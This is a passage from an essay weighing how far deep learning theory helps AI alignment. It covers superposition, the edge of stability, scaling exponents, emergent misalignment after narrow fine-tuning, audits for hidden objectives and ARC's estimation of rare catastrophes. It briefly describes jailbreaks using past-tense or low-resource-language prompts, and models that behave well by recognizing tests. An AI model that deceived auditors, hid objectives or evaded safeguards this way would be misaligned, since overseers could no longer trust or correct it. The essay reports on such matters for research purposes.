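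Jeffares and van der Schaar use a deliberately absurd example to criticize explanations that fit one phenomenon and nothing else. They count how many of a network's rounded parameters are prime numbers and show that the count tracks test performance in both double descent and grokking. This correlation is no reason to try to improve a network by changing how many of its parameters are prime. In their view, an explanation is useful when it improves a general theory that applies elsewhere.

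By that standard, they still see value in studying double descent, lottery tickets and grokking. Double descent led researchers to rethink the supposed trade-off between models that are too simple and models that are too flexible. Work on lottery tickets influenced methods for compressing models and for fine-tuning only some of their weights. Studying grokking exposed numerical errors in a standard component of neural networks, and researchers designed a more stable version.

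Grokking may also have the most to offer alignment. Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned clock arithmetic and found that it turned numbers into angles and added the angles. This let them measure how much of the circuit was in place at each point in training, and they found that it had been growing steadily for a long time before test accuracy jumped. A safety team worried about sudden changes in a model would want a similar measure, but building one for deception would require knowing what circuit to look for.

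The lazy and rich limits also help explain grokking. Large initial weights make a network lazy, so it first fits its training data with nearly fixed features and generalizes only later, once the features have changed. If this account is right, theorists were studying one process under two names, and the contrived settings that make grokking look irrelevant also make the process easy to see. Grokking in the strict sense may never occur in a frontier model. A milder version is more plausible, because Jeffares and van der Schaar cite studies in which robustness to attack, or performance on unfamiliar data, kept improving after ordinary test scores had levelled off.

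### Five features in two neurons

The toy model with the clearest effect on alignment practice came from interpretability researchers, who had noticed that single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, proposed superposition as an explanation. Under this hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of neuron activity and letting the directions overlap.

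One of their models squeezes five features into two neurons and then tries to reconstruct all five:

h = Wx, and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the five features, h holds the two neurons' values, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When features are often active, the trained model stores the two most important and drops the rest. When they are rarely active, it stores all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

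The pentagon works because rare features are seldom active together. Neighbouring corners are 72° apart, so when feature 1 is active with strength 1, its neighbours pick up a false signal of cos 72°, or about 0.31. A threshold of b = −0.31 removes this signal but also lowers the reading for feature 1 to 0.69. The scheme fails when features 1 and 3 are both active, because both then read as zero, while feature 2, which lies between them, reads as 0.31 although it is absent. But if each feature is active 1% of the time, only about 2% of the cases with any active feature have more than one.

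If real networks store features this way, looking at neurons one at a time is hopeless, but an algorithm might recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder attempts this. It is a second, small network that translates the activity h of a language model into a much longer list of numbers z and back again into a reconstruction h′. Training minimizes

‖h − h′‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

so that the reconstruction is accurate while most of the numbers in z stay at zero. Each number that does become active is a candidate feature.

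Researchers soon scaled the method up. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic broke a layer of 512 neurons in a tiny language model into more than 4,000 features, many of which people could name. A year later Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including some related to deception and flattery, and showed that strengthening a feature changed the model's behaviour.

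Results since then have been mixed. When OpenAI replaced part of GPT-4's activity with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction in 2024, performance dropped to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power, so the features missed a good deal of what the model relied on. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a simple linear classifier using a model's raw activity detected harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts better than one using autoencoder features. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. That same month, Anthropic described an exercise in which four teams looked for a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model. Three teams found it, and sparse autoencoders were among the tools that helped.

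These findings are compatible. A team that already knows what it wants to detect can collect examples and train a simple classifier. Sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding something nobody thought to look for, which is how Anthropic used them in its 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. They are one audit tool among several, and a feature with a convincing label may still be incomplete or misleading.

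The pentagon gave researchers a reason to look for more features than neurons and suggested what kind of method would find them. It does not guarantee that the method finds the features a real model uses. Simon and colleagues note that interpretability still rests on assumptions nobody has properly formalized, including that features are directions and that only a few are active at once. They think theory could establish when these assumptions hold. Much of the original work on superposition consisted of experiments on a very small network, so deep learning theory in the narrow sense deserves only part of the credit.

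### Which simplifications block transfer?

Infinite width is the least realistic assumption in the table, yet it did no harm in the case of μP. How large each update should be depends on how sums of many terms grow, which is nearly the same at width 4,096 as at infinity. Many theorists regard every real network as a rough approximation to an infinite one, much as a weather model approximates a continuous atmosphere with a grid. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and say that it would be false if being finite had some general benefit that nothing else could provide. Consistent with the hypothesis, Yang, Hu and colleagues found that widening a small GPT-3-style model from 256 to 32,768 with μP improved it at almost every point in training.

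But assuming infinite width also removes superposition. A network packs five features into two neurons because it has too few neurons to give each feature its own, which it could do if the supply were unlimited. A theorist who starts from infinite width and a fixed number of features would therefore have no reason to expect superposition, the problem sparse autoencoders are designed to solve.

Theorists can partly work around the obstacles posed by the optimizer and depth. They first derived μP for plain gradient descent and then extended it to Adam. Extending it to deeper networks has been harder because each layer's contribution can naturally be shrunk in two ways as layers are added, and in transformers the two lead to different solutions. Simon and colleagues say it is not yet clear which one matters more. Engineers can settle such questions by trying both, so these gaps slow transfer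 but don't prevent it.

Simplified data and objectives limit theory's usefulness for alignment more than its other simplifications do. Random inputs contain no users, instructions or tests, so a network trained on them cannot learn to treat a test differently from real use. Fixed labels leave out the loop in which a model's behaviour determines what it learns next. Simon and colleagues argue that theory can be useful even if it explains only one component of a language model. μP supports their argument for training settings. The equivalent for behaviour would be a solvable model in which the data contain both a rule and occasions to break it, and rewards depend on what the learner tries. Theorists could start with a model as small as the pentagon example.

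## Does theory predict anything, or only explain afterwards?

A common complaint about deep learning theory is that it mostly derives results experimenters have already found instead of predicting new ones. Such retrodiction can deepen understanding, but it usually comes too late to help a safety team, which has to choose training data, tests and safeguards before a model misbehaves.

Agreement with the data is also weaker evidence for an explanation that comes after the fact, because the theorist knew the result and could adjust the assumptions until the derivation reached it. The complaint that theory only explains results afterwards is unfair to the best recent work on training, including μP, but fairer to work on how models behave.

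### Three explanations for one curve

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has trained three models, which cheat on 2%, 4% and 8% of coding tasks. Between models, the company doubled the number of parameters, the number of training tasks whose checkers a model could fool, and the length of reinforcement learning. It is now planning a fourth.

| Possible cause | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 (planned) | Forecast for Model 4 |
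|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (billions) | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 16% |
| Tasks with a faulty checker | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Reinforcement learning steps | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 8% |

Each of these causes fits the three known rates perfectly if cheating is proportional to it. But the resulting forecasts for the fourth model differ by a factor of eight, and each cause calls for a different remedy. If faulty checkers are to blame, building a smaller model would be expensive and wouldn't reduce cheating.

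The team cannot settle the matter by further analyzing the same three rates. It could train two small models that differ only in their checkers. It could also ask supporters of each explanation to write down a forecast before anyone trains Model 4. A result near 2% would then be strong evidence against two of the three explanations.

### Forecasts before training

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that AI research rarely makes forecasts of this kind. The title borrows film crews' phrase for leaving a mistake for the editors to correct. They say AI developers do the same when they train a model on loosely curated data, find that it misbehaves, and patch it with further training or filters. When the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which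 left the underlying bias in place. Safety training can be just as superficial, and people have got around it by asking a harmful question in the past tense or in a language with little training data.

The paper's example of good science is a prediction Charles Darwin made in 1862. After examining an orchid from Madagascar that kept its nectar in a tube nearly 30 centimetres long, he reasoned that a moth with an equally long proboscis must exist to pollinate it. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. AI researchers, by contrast, describe finished models in great detail but seldom predict what a model will do. The main exception is the loss at the end of pre-training, which companies predict well enough to plan a training run and to notice early when something has gone wrong.

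Biderman and colleagues propose measuring progress by three increasingly difficult abilities: predicting a property of a model before training ends, intervening when training is heading toward a bad result, and designing a procedure that reliably produces the property developers want. In the invented example, these would mean forecasting the rate of cheating, replacing faulty checkers when the rate starts to rise, and building a training process that produces an honest model from the start. They add that none of these abilities proves understanding. A curve fitted to past runs may forecast well without explaining anything.

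One example of a real prediction concerns memorization, where a model can repeat passages of its training data word for word. Researchers hypothesized in advance that a model would be more likely to memorize data it saw late in training. The first experiments found that order made no difference, but later work with better methods confirmed the hypothesis. Predicting which passages a large model will memorize is still an open problem. Partly trained versions of the large model are a better guide than fully trained smaller models, so a developer worried about private data would learn more by checking the large model during training.

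Biderman and colleagues also respond to safety researchers who say they can't wait for deeper understanding while companies are releasing models. They accept that short-term fixes are often necessary and say a science of training would supplement them. But they attribute many recurring failures, such as jailbreaks, directly to the habit of fixing problems afterwards. Examples of failed patches only weakly support that claim. Comparing patched models with models whose developers had tried to prevent the same problems during training would test it better.

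Jeffares and van der Schaar judge an explanation more by how much it covers than by when it was proposed. They distinguish narrow ad hoc hypotheses, built to fit one surprising result, from broad explanatory theories, which cover some general aspect of deep learning and can be wrong in many places. The distinction comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who objected to protecting a theory from contrary evidence by adding hypotheses with no testable consequences of their own. Their joke example of an ad hoc hypothesis explains grokking and double descent by counting the prime numbers among a network's parameters. The supposed trade-off between models that are too simple and too flexible is a broad theory, because it implied that developers should stop enlarging a model once its test error started to rise, and double descent could show that this advice was sometimes wrong.

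Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that we already have a perfect explanation of everything a network does. Given its weights and an input, anyone with enough computing power can calculate each neuron's value, the output, and the next update to every weight. But this calculation gives developers no general principle to apply to the next model. A useful theory has to leave out most of this detail and still get the answer right. To discourage explanations tailored to known results, Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend preregistration, in which researchers publicly record a hypothesis and a method before running the experiment.

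### The case for looking at the data first

Some of the best theories in science came after the data. Max Planck found his law of radiation by fitting measurements, whereas Dmitri Mendeleev predicted elements that nobody had seen. *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing* (Chen, 2025) uses this contrast to argue that economists should usually look at their data before they theorize.

Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, starts with a simple model in which each idea has a true quality and researchers observe that quality plus random noise. Suppose there are 100 ideas, their true qualities average 0 with a typical spread of 1, and the noise has the same spread. A theorist who picks an idea without looking at the observations gets a true quality of 0 on average. One who picks the idea with the highest observed quality gets, on average, an observed quality of about 3.5 and a true quality of about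 1.8. Looking first leads the theorist to overestimate the idea's quality by a factor of two, but also to find a much better idea.

The case for looking at the data first is weaker in the model when some theories are much better than others. If theorists must commit in advance, bad theories tend to fail and good ones survive, which Chen calls Darwinian learning. Looking first instead allows statistical learning, in which seeing the data improves the ideas. In one simulation, where good theories ruled out the worst 98% of ideas and bad theories ruled out none, looking first lowered the average quality of published ideas by 30%. The two approaches did equally well when good theories ruled out 75%. With less noisy data, looking first did better even when theories differed greatly.

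Chen thinks looking at the data first is usually best in economics, because the field has large datasets and mature theories of fairly similar quality. Deep learning theory meets only the first condition. Theorists can run thousands of small experiments and record every weight, but they disagree about basic explanations, and Simon and colleagues describe their own theory as still emerging. Requiring theorists to commit to predictions before seeing results should therefore help more in deep learning than in economics.

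Chen's readers want the best idea and can tolerate an inflated estimate of how good it is. So can an engineer choosing between optimizers, or a safety team choosing which of 100 safeguards to develop further. But a safety team also needs an accurate estimate when it decides whether the chosen safeguard is good enough for release, because a team that believed the measured 3.5 would actually have only 1.8. Chen also assumes that someone eventually tests each idea on new data. A safety team can run that test before release for common failures, but a rare and catastrophic failure might have to happen before the team gets any informative new data about it.

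### The edge of stability

Experimenters found a pattern in how sharply the loss curves, and theorists later explained it in detail, which makes it a good test of the complaint about hindsight. In the one-parameter example from the beginning, the loss is (2w − 6)², and its second derivative, or curvature, is 8 everywhere. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the best value, w = 3, by 1 − 8η, where η is the learning rate.

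| Learning rate η | 2/η | Multiplier | First values of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 0.6 | 1, 1.8, 2.28 |
| 0.25 | 8 | −1 | 1, 5, 1 |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | −1.4 | 1, 5.8, −0.92 |

w approaches 3 with the smallest learning rate, but with the largest, each step overshoots by more than the last. The boundary between these behaviors is where the curvature equals 2/η. In a network with many parameters, the loss curves by different amounts in different directions, and researchers call the largest curvature the sharpness. It is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. On a bowl-shaped (quadratic) loss, gradient descent diverges if the sharpness exceeds 2/η, so it was natural to assume that successful training keeps the sharpness below that value.

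In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at each step. With a learning rate of 0.01, the stability threshold for the sharpness, or maximum curvature of the loss, is 200. The sharpness climbed to 200, the weights began to swing back and forth, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped. Classical theory did not predict what happened next. Training continued successfully while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. The loss rose and fell from step to step but decreased in the long run.

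When the team cut the learning rate partway through another run, which raised the threshold from 200 to 300, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at the new threshold. Very small learning rates avoided the threshold, but training took much longer, in one case 3,700 steps instead of 1,000.

Theory had not predicted any of this. Other researchers had seen parts of the pattern, and Jastrzębski and colleagues had more or less conjectured all of it in 2020, but they were extrapolating from experiments with smaller batches.

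An explanation followed in 2022, when Damian and colleagues published *Self-Stabilization* (2022). Suppose the weights swing around an average position w̄ along the most sharply curved direction u, and x is their current distance from w̄. The gradient they meet is approximately

∇L(w̄) + x·S·u + ½x²·∇S(w̄)

where S is the sharpness. The first term is the ordinary gradient, which lowers the loss. The second produces the swings. Earlier analyses stopped there and missed the third, which is proportional to the gradient of the sharpness itself. Since gradient descent moves against the gradient, every swing also pushes the weights towards a flatter region. Swings twice as large push four times as hard. When the sharpness passes 2/η, the swings grow until they force it back down, and then they shrink.

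That explains a known result, so it is retrodiction, though the paper also made precise predictions for the loss and the sharpness during training. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, then gave a simpler account that covers many unstable directions at once. They stopped trying to follow each swing and derived an equation for the average path, which they call a central flow. With one unstable direction, it is

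dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

where σ² is the average squared size of the swings. To find σ², they used the observed fact that the sharpness stops at 2/η. Only one value of σ² makes the flattening effect of the swings exactly cancel the tendency of the sharpness to rise.

This calculation therefore assumes the plateau rather than predicting it, but the equation did predict the size of the swings and the path of the weights. In a test on an image-recognition transformer, the calculated σ² matched the measured swings, and the calculated path stayed close to the real weights over the long run, while the standard smooth approximation to gradient descent drifted away. The team derived similar equations for RMSProp, a close relative of Adam, and tested them on several kinds of network. The derivations are informal, so confidence in them rests on the experiments.

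These results show that theorists can move from explaining a surprising result to predicting quantities that the original experimenters had not explained. The theory is still far from covering a frontier training run. Developers almost never use full-batch training, and with smaller batches the sharpness does not settle at a fixed value. The theory also does not explain why sharpness rises. In one standard image network trained with tiny steps, it rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Simon and colleagues report proofs of such a rise for deep linear networks but no quantitative explanation for realistic ones. The rise disappears in the lazy infinite-width limit, so that simplification cannot explain it.

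### Can anyone derive a scaling exponent?

Scaling laws offer the opposite case, in which developers have good forecasts and little theory. The loss of a language model falls along a smooth curve as the amount of training data grows. A common form of the law is

loss = floor + A·P^(−α)

where P is the number of training tokens, A is a constant, and the exponent α sets how quickly extra data helps. If α is 0.1, ten times as much data leaves 79% of the loss above the floor. If α is 0.2, it leaves 63%. Developers measure α on smaller runs and extend the curve to a larger one. The forecast can be accurate even if nobody knows why α has the value it does.

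Theorists have many explanations of why the curve is a power law. Simon and colleagues list several, including the number of dimensions in which the data vary, how a network packs overlapping features into its neurons, and power laws hidden in the tasks. The exponent may also depend on the design of the network and the optimizer. As in the invented cheating example, several mechanisms can produce a similar curve but would imply different things about a new dataset. Simon and colleagues admit that no framework can yet robustly calculate the exponents in advance.

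The best partial exception is *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026). For the case where the amount of data limits performance, it calculates α from two properties of the text. The first, β, describes how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens as they get further apart. The second, γ, describes how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict with more of the preceding text.

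The argument has three steps:

- At a distance of n tokens, the link has a strength of about n^(−β). Random noise in a sample of P tokens is about 1/√P, so a model can detect links only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)).
- A model that uses n tokens of context still has avoidable uncertainty of about n^(−γ).
- Putting the detectable distance in place of n gives a loss above the floor of about P^(−γ/(2β)), so α = γ/(2β).

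For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, which gives α = 0.185. With ten times as much data, a model can use about 3.7 times as much context, and its loss above the floor falls to about 65% of what it was. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the calculated α is 0.141. Both values of α agreed with the measured curves over most of the range tested. Cagnetta and colleagues did not adjust either value to fit the curve of loss against data.

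This is much stronger than fitting a curve, but it is not quite a forecast made before training, because the team could not measure γ directly from the text and instead estimated it from language models already trained on that text. Several network designs gave consistent values, which is some reassurance that γ is a property of the data. For WikiText, the link between tokens weakens with distance in two stages, and the team used only the first, which covers the distances its models could exploit. That choice is reasonable, but it gave the team some freedom. The calculated WikiText exponent also has an uncertainty of ±0.025.

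The experiments reached useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens, while frontier models train on trillions of tokens and can accept contexts of 100,000 or more. The derivation also assumes that a network quickly learns to use any context within reach, and Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks and kernel methods to fail this condition. They suggest that many deep architectures, including some that are not transformers, will share the same exponent on the same data. Others can test this on new networks and datasets, so it is a broad theory in Jeffares and van der Schaar's sense.

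A safety team would still need to predict behaviour from loss. A model's loss is an average over ordinary text, so two models with equal loss could cheat at very different rates. Biderman and colleagues note that researchers have extended forecasts to some benchmark scores, and they call for similar forecasts of bias, robustness and safety.

### Emergent misalignment

A safety team would probably most like to forecast behaviour that spreads from one situation to another. Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a well-behaved model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly when asked unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

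*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a version that used risky financial data and Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters. The table shows the results before and after fine-tuning.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of misaligned answers | 0.0% | 40.7% |
| Average alignment score | 98.7 | 45.2 |
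| Score on a test of honesty | 56.3% | 46.2% |

Generalization bounds could not have warned anyone about this, because here they would cover only new questions about finance.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) later tried to explain the effect in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looking for its sources in the training process, the original model and the data. They first searched for a different training schedule that would fit the narrow examples equally well without spreading the bad behaviour, but found no strong example for the one fine-tuning task they tried. This is consistent with the broad change being an easy way for the network to fit the narrow data, but a few failed searches cannot show that no better solution exists.

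Fine-tuning also shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions for the narrow examples and the unrelated evaluation questions, with moderate to high overlap. This helps explain how the behaviour spreads, but measuring the overlap requires a model that already misbehaves.

A fine-tuned model is much more misaligned on some questions than on others. Zhang and colleagues' most useful result for a safety team is that the original model's internal activity on a question could predict the fine-tuned model's detailed alignment scores. Because that activity is recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, this is closer to a real forecast than the other explanations are. But it is based on a statistical pattern, with no derivation of why the pattern should hold. Before relying on it, a team would need to know that a predictor built from one set of fine-tuned models also works for a new dataset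 or model.

The steering experiment also tested whether fine-tuning moves the direction that represents honesty in a model's internal activity. Steering means adding a chosen direction to that activity while the model runs. The researchers extracted an honesty direction from the well-behaved model and applied it to the misaligned one. If fine-tuning had moved the direction, the old one should have helped little. Two versions of the method raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, above the original model's 56.3%. They reduced misaligned answers only to 24.2% and 20.8%, so a model can become more honest and still behave badly in other ways. The test could have failed, which makes it better evidence than an explanation fitted to known results, but the idea behind it came more from interpretability and experiment than from deep learning theory.

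Theorists have one plausible way to attempt a forecast if the neural tangent kernel stays accurate during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning the model, a team could calculate the kernel between the narrow examples and a list of unrelated questions, then publish a forecast of which answers will get worse and by how much. If such forecasts held up on new models and datasets, a company that lets customers fine-tune its models could reject a dangerous dataset before training on it.

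## Do incentives keep theorists and safety teams apart?

A reliable forecast of how bad behaviour spreads during fine-tuning would help safety teams, but it might do little for the career of the theorist who produced it. Academic theorists win jobs and grants largely through conference papers, while safety teams have to judge a particular model before its release date. If these incentives keep the two groups working on different problems, even good theory may never reach alignment practice. The evidence for this explanation is mostly testimony. The closest thing to a test is a group of theorists who work only on safety, and its record suggests that incentives are not the main cause.

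### What earns a theorist credit

Simon and colleagues advise newcomers to prefer simple, useful ideas to difficult theorems, but warn that reviewers may disagree because conferences tend to reward technical complexity. They also say that researchers often feel pressure to add some engineering benefit to a scientific paper, which usually weakens the science and hardly affects practice. A theorist can therefore have reasons to make a result look both harder and more useful than it is. Simon and colleagues know the system well, but these are their impressions, and they don't compare accepted and rejected papers.

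In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt call the use of mathematics to impress readers "mathiness", a term from the economist Paul Romer. Early in Lipton's PhD, an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations because they tend to convince reviewers of technical depth, even when they are hard to decipher. Steinhardt admits that one of his own papers discussed "staged strong Doeblin chains", which had little to do with the paper's proposed algorithm.

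The paper that introduced the optimizer Adam included a theorem about convex losses, which have no separate valleys to get stuck in. Neural network losses are not convex, and other researchers later showed that the proof was wrong. Engineers kept using Adam because they had adopted it for its results, not the theorem. A practitioner who has met a few theorems like this has good reason to skip the next one, even if it is useful.

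Lipton and Steinhardt took many of their examples from their own work and say their account of the causes is speculative. They suspect the field grew faster than its supply of experienced reviewers and that inexperienced reviewers are easier to impress with irrelevant theorems. Their complaint covers machine learning as a whole, so it doesn't show that theorists are worse than other researchers in this respect.

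Paper counts give some indication of which topics attract attention. Jeffares and van der Schaar counted the papers at three leading conferences in 2024 that contain the phrase "double descent", "grokking" or "lottery ticket". The table shows their counts alongside the approximate number of papers each conference accepted.

| Conference | Papers containing a phrase | Papers accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
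| NeurIPS | 149 | 4,000 | 4% |
| ICML | 132 | 2,600 | 5% |
| ICLR | 108 | 2,300 | 5% |

That is a lot of attention for three effects that seldom matter to people training large models. But the count includes any paper that uses one of the phrases even once, so it overstates how many researchers work on these effects. It also doesn't show why they do. One likely reason is that the experiments can be cheap and still give researchers a puzzle to explain, as with a small network that groks modular arithmetic on a single graphics card.

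Researchers interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023) disagree about how well the research system works. Andrew Gordon Wilson complains of a herd mentality, in which working on fashionable topics brings quick recognition but seldom leads to a lasting contribution. Lipton says the value of yet another paper of "provable bounds" depends on whether the bounded quantity relates to what practitioners need.

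Kyunghyun Cho thinks theory has already helped practice a lot. In the early 1990s, researchers identified vanishing gradients, a problem where the training signal shrinks as it passes back through a network's layers. If each of 20 layers halves the signal, only about a millionth of it remains. Academic rewards did not stop this research from leading to shortcut connections, which carry the signal past each layer and are still used in transformers.

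### What a safety team has to deliver

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 75 days after it released GPT-6 Astra, while NeurIPS takes about four months to decide whether to accept a paper. A safety team that waited for peer review of a new theory could easily miss the release the theory was meant to inform.

The team also needs to know whether a particular model, with particular safeguards, will evade its monitor or misuse a password. A theorem about a broad class of networks seldom answers that, but a test that catches the model misbehaving does. Such teams produce tools like A3 and AuditBench, both described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. A3 is an AI agent that fine-tunes models to remove safety failures with little human help. AuditBench is a set of 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours, used to compare auditing methods. Theorists could use AuditBench too,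 because they could check their predictions against the known behaviours.

Alignment researchers disagree about what most of their field does. Paul Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he divides most alignment research into work on shaping how models generalize, preventing malicious behaviour and detecting misalignment. A commenter replied that most of the effort goes into building reinforcement learning tasks loosely associated with good behaviour. Christiano was willing to count that as an existing technique. If the commenter is right, the typical safety researcher adjusts how a model is trained and observes the result, so gains little from a derivation that takes years.

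Much of what safety teams learn never reaches theorists. Details of a failed safeguard can help attackers, and details of training can help competitors, so companies have reasons to keep both secret. METR's assessment of Anthropic is heavily redacted as a result. Published surveys also underrepresent some work. Arb Research, which reviews technical safety work, says it tries to include early and hard-to-describe projects but mostly captures those that researchers could already write a paper about.

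This account of safety teams is inferred from release dates and publications. Data on whom the companies hire and promote, and for what work, would test it better.

### Who can watch a frontier model train

Only a frontier model's developer can record its weights and gradients throughout training. An outside theorist usually gets only the finished model, often through a service that returns just text. This access is enough to test a claim about the model's answers, but testing a theory of training requires checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and usually the training data.

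Some open projects release both checkpoints and training data. Pythia, a family of language models that Biderman and colleagues released in 2023, has up to 12 billion parameters and includes 154 checkpoints per model and the exact order of the training data. Researchers have used it to study memorization. But the Pythia models did not go through the long reinforcement learning on agentic tasks that shapes frontier models, so researchers can't use them to study how a model learns to cheat on such tasks. Size is another obstacle. At two bytes per parameter, 154 checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model would take up about 300 terabytes, and few universities could run the model even if a company shared the files.

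The history of μP suggests that access to large models matters. Several of the researchers who developed it worked at OpenAI, and the team could test its rule on a version of GPT-3. Most academic theorists could not have run that experiment, and without it engineers elsewhere would have had less reason to believe the rule.

Yet lack of access to frontier models can't be the whole problem, because theorists also can't reliably predict the behaviour of models that anyone may study, such as Pythia. Scaling exponents, for example, are still hard to derive even for small language models trained on public text.

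### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Interpretability researchers face a similar choice between understanding a model fully and finding something useful before its release. Simon and colleagues report that the field has recently split into an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full scientific explanation of what networks compute, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants interventions for particular cases.

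*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists two of the pragmatic camp's main documents, both from Google DeepMind. One is the interpretability team's announcement about sparse autoencoders. In the other, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed choosing problems that matter directly for safety and measuring progress on concrete tasks. Nanda has experience with the ambitious approach from his work on grokking.

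One commenter on *Returning to ARC* thinks the field was wrong to largely give up on full understanding, because partial methods only detect symptoms of deeper causes. Christiano also likes the ambitious approach, but he calls it extremely hard and says he understands why people choose more pragmatic ones.

The split fits the idea that pressure for quick results drives out theory, but DeepMind's team also had a scientific reason to change direction, because a simple classifier had beaten its sparse autoencoders. A team without deadlines might have made the same decision.

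### Theorists who work only on safety

If academic rewards were the main obstacle, theory done for the sake of safety should reach developers more often. ARC is a good place to look. ARC describes its mission as aligning future machine learning systems with human interests, and it can pursue a question for years whether or not a conference would publish the answer. (Groups that apply singular learning theory to safety are another case.)

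ARC's central aim is to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic when the event is too rare to appear in tests. Suppose M is the model and C is a detector that outputs 1 for a catastrophic answer and 0 for any other. The quantity of interest is

p = average of C(M(x)) over the inputs x that the model will meet

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) points out that random sampling cannot measure p if C almost never outputs 1. If p is one in a billion, a million random tests will find no input on which C outputs 1 99.9% of the time.

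Knowing how the network works could make it easier to estimate the chance of a rare catastrophe. In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the detector outputs 1 only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds once in a million cases. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Finding one by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ tests, but estimating the probability of each condition separately takes only about three million in total. The hard part is establishing that the conditions are independent.

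ARC's current goal is more modest than estimating such tiny numbers. It wants a method that does at least as well as sampling for any network, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure. Averaged over many questions about the network, the method should satisfy

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. This is the accuracy that sampling achieves. With ε = 0.01, for example, the method gets the time of 10,000 runs, and for an output that is 0 or 1 equally often, its typical error may be at most 0.005. ARC expects that a method able to match sampling everywhere would do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure to exploit.

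The method must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must derive the answer from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a rough analysis puts a network's average output at 0, but the network then outputs 1 on 100 random inputs. Sampling would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic method would adjust the average for only those 100 inputs, so its estimate would stay very close to 0 until someone explained the pattern. This caution is useful for safety because a model can behave well in every test by recognizing tests.

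### ARC's results so far

ARC has methods that compete with sampling on several mathematical problems involving randomness, such as estimating how often a set of random constraints all hold at once. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher reports a method that beats sampling on neural networks with random weights. The method tracks statistics such as averages and correlations from layer to layer. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve on its methods for these networks.

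Progress is much slower on trained networks, which are the ones that matter for safety. The same researcher writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of the structure that training creates, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Christiano says ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. Its test cases include a network with 432 parameters.

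In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC also got discouraging results when they compared ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs from small transformer language models. Methods inspired by ARC's theory did better than random sampling but worse than importance sampling, an established technique that looks for inputs likely to produce the rare output. One early experiment cannot show whether the approach will work, but this one gave developers no reason to switch to it.

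ARC never promised quick results. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), which set out ARC's programme, warned that the proposed uses in machine learning were not straightforward. Christiano now puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. He was recruiting staff when he wrote this, so he had little reason to understate ARC's prospects. He thinks the safety community undervalues this kind of work, and that if ARC's approach fails, there is a good chance this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

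Developers can't use ARC's estimators on frontier models yet, and none of the methods in the September 2026 safety documents came from them. ARC has had more influence through concepts. In its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, ARC posed the problem of how to get a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. Experimenters took up the problem, and Anthropic's researchers still test methods for a closely related one. Conceptual influence of this kind is the mildest grade of transfer, and the report contained little deep learning theory.

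ARC's plan also requires access to the training process. A developer or attacker could in principle scramble a finished network so thoroughly that nobody could work out its structure in a reasonable time. ARC therefore proposes to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms, which only the developer can do for a frontier model.

### What ARC's record says about incentives

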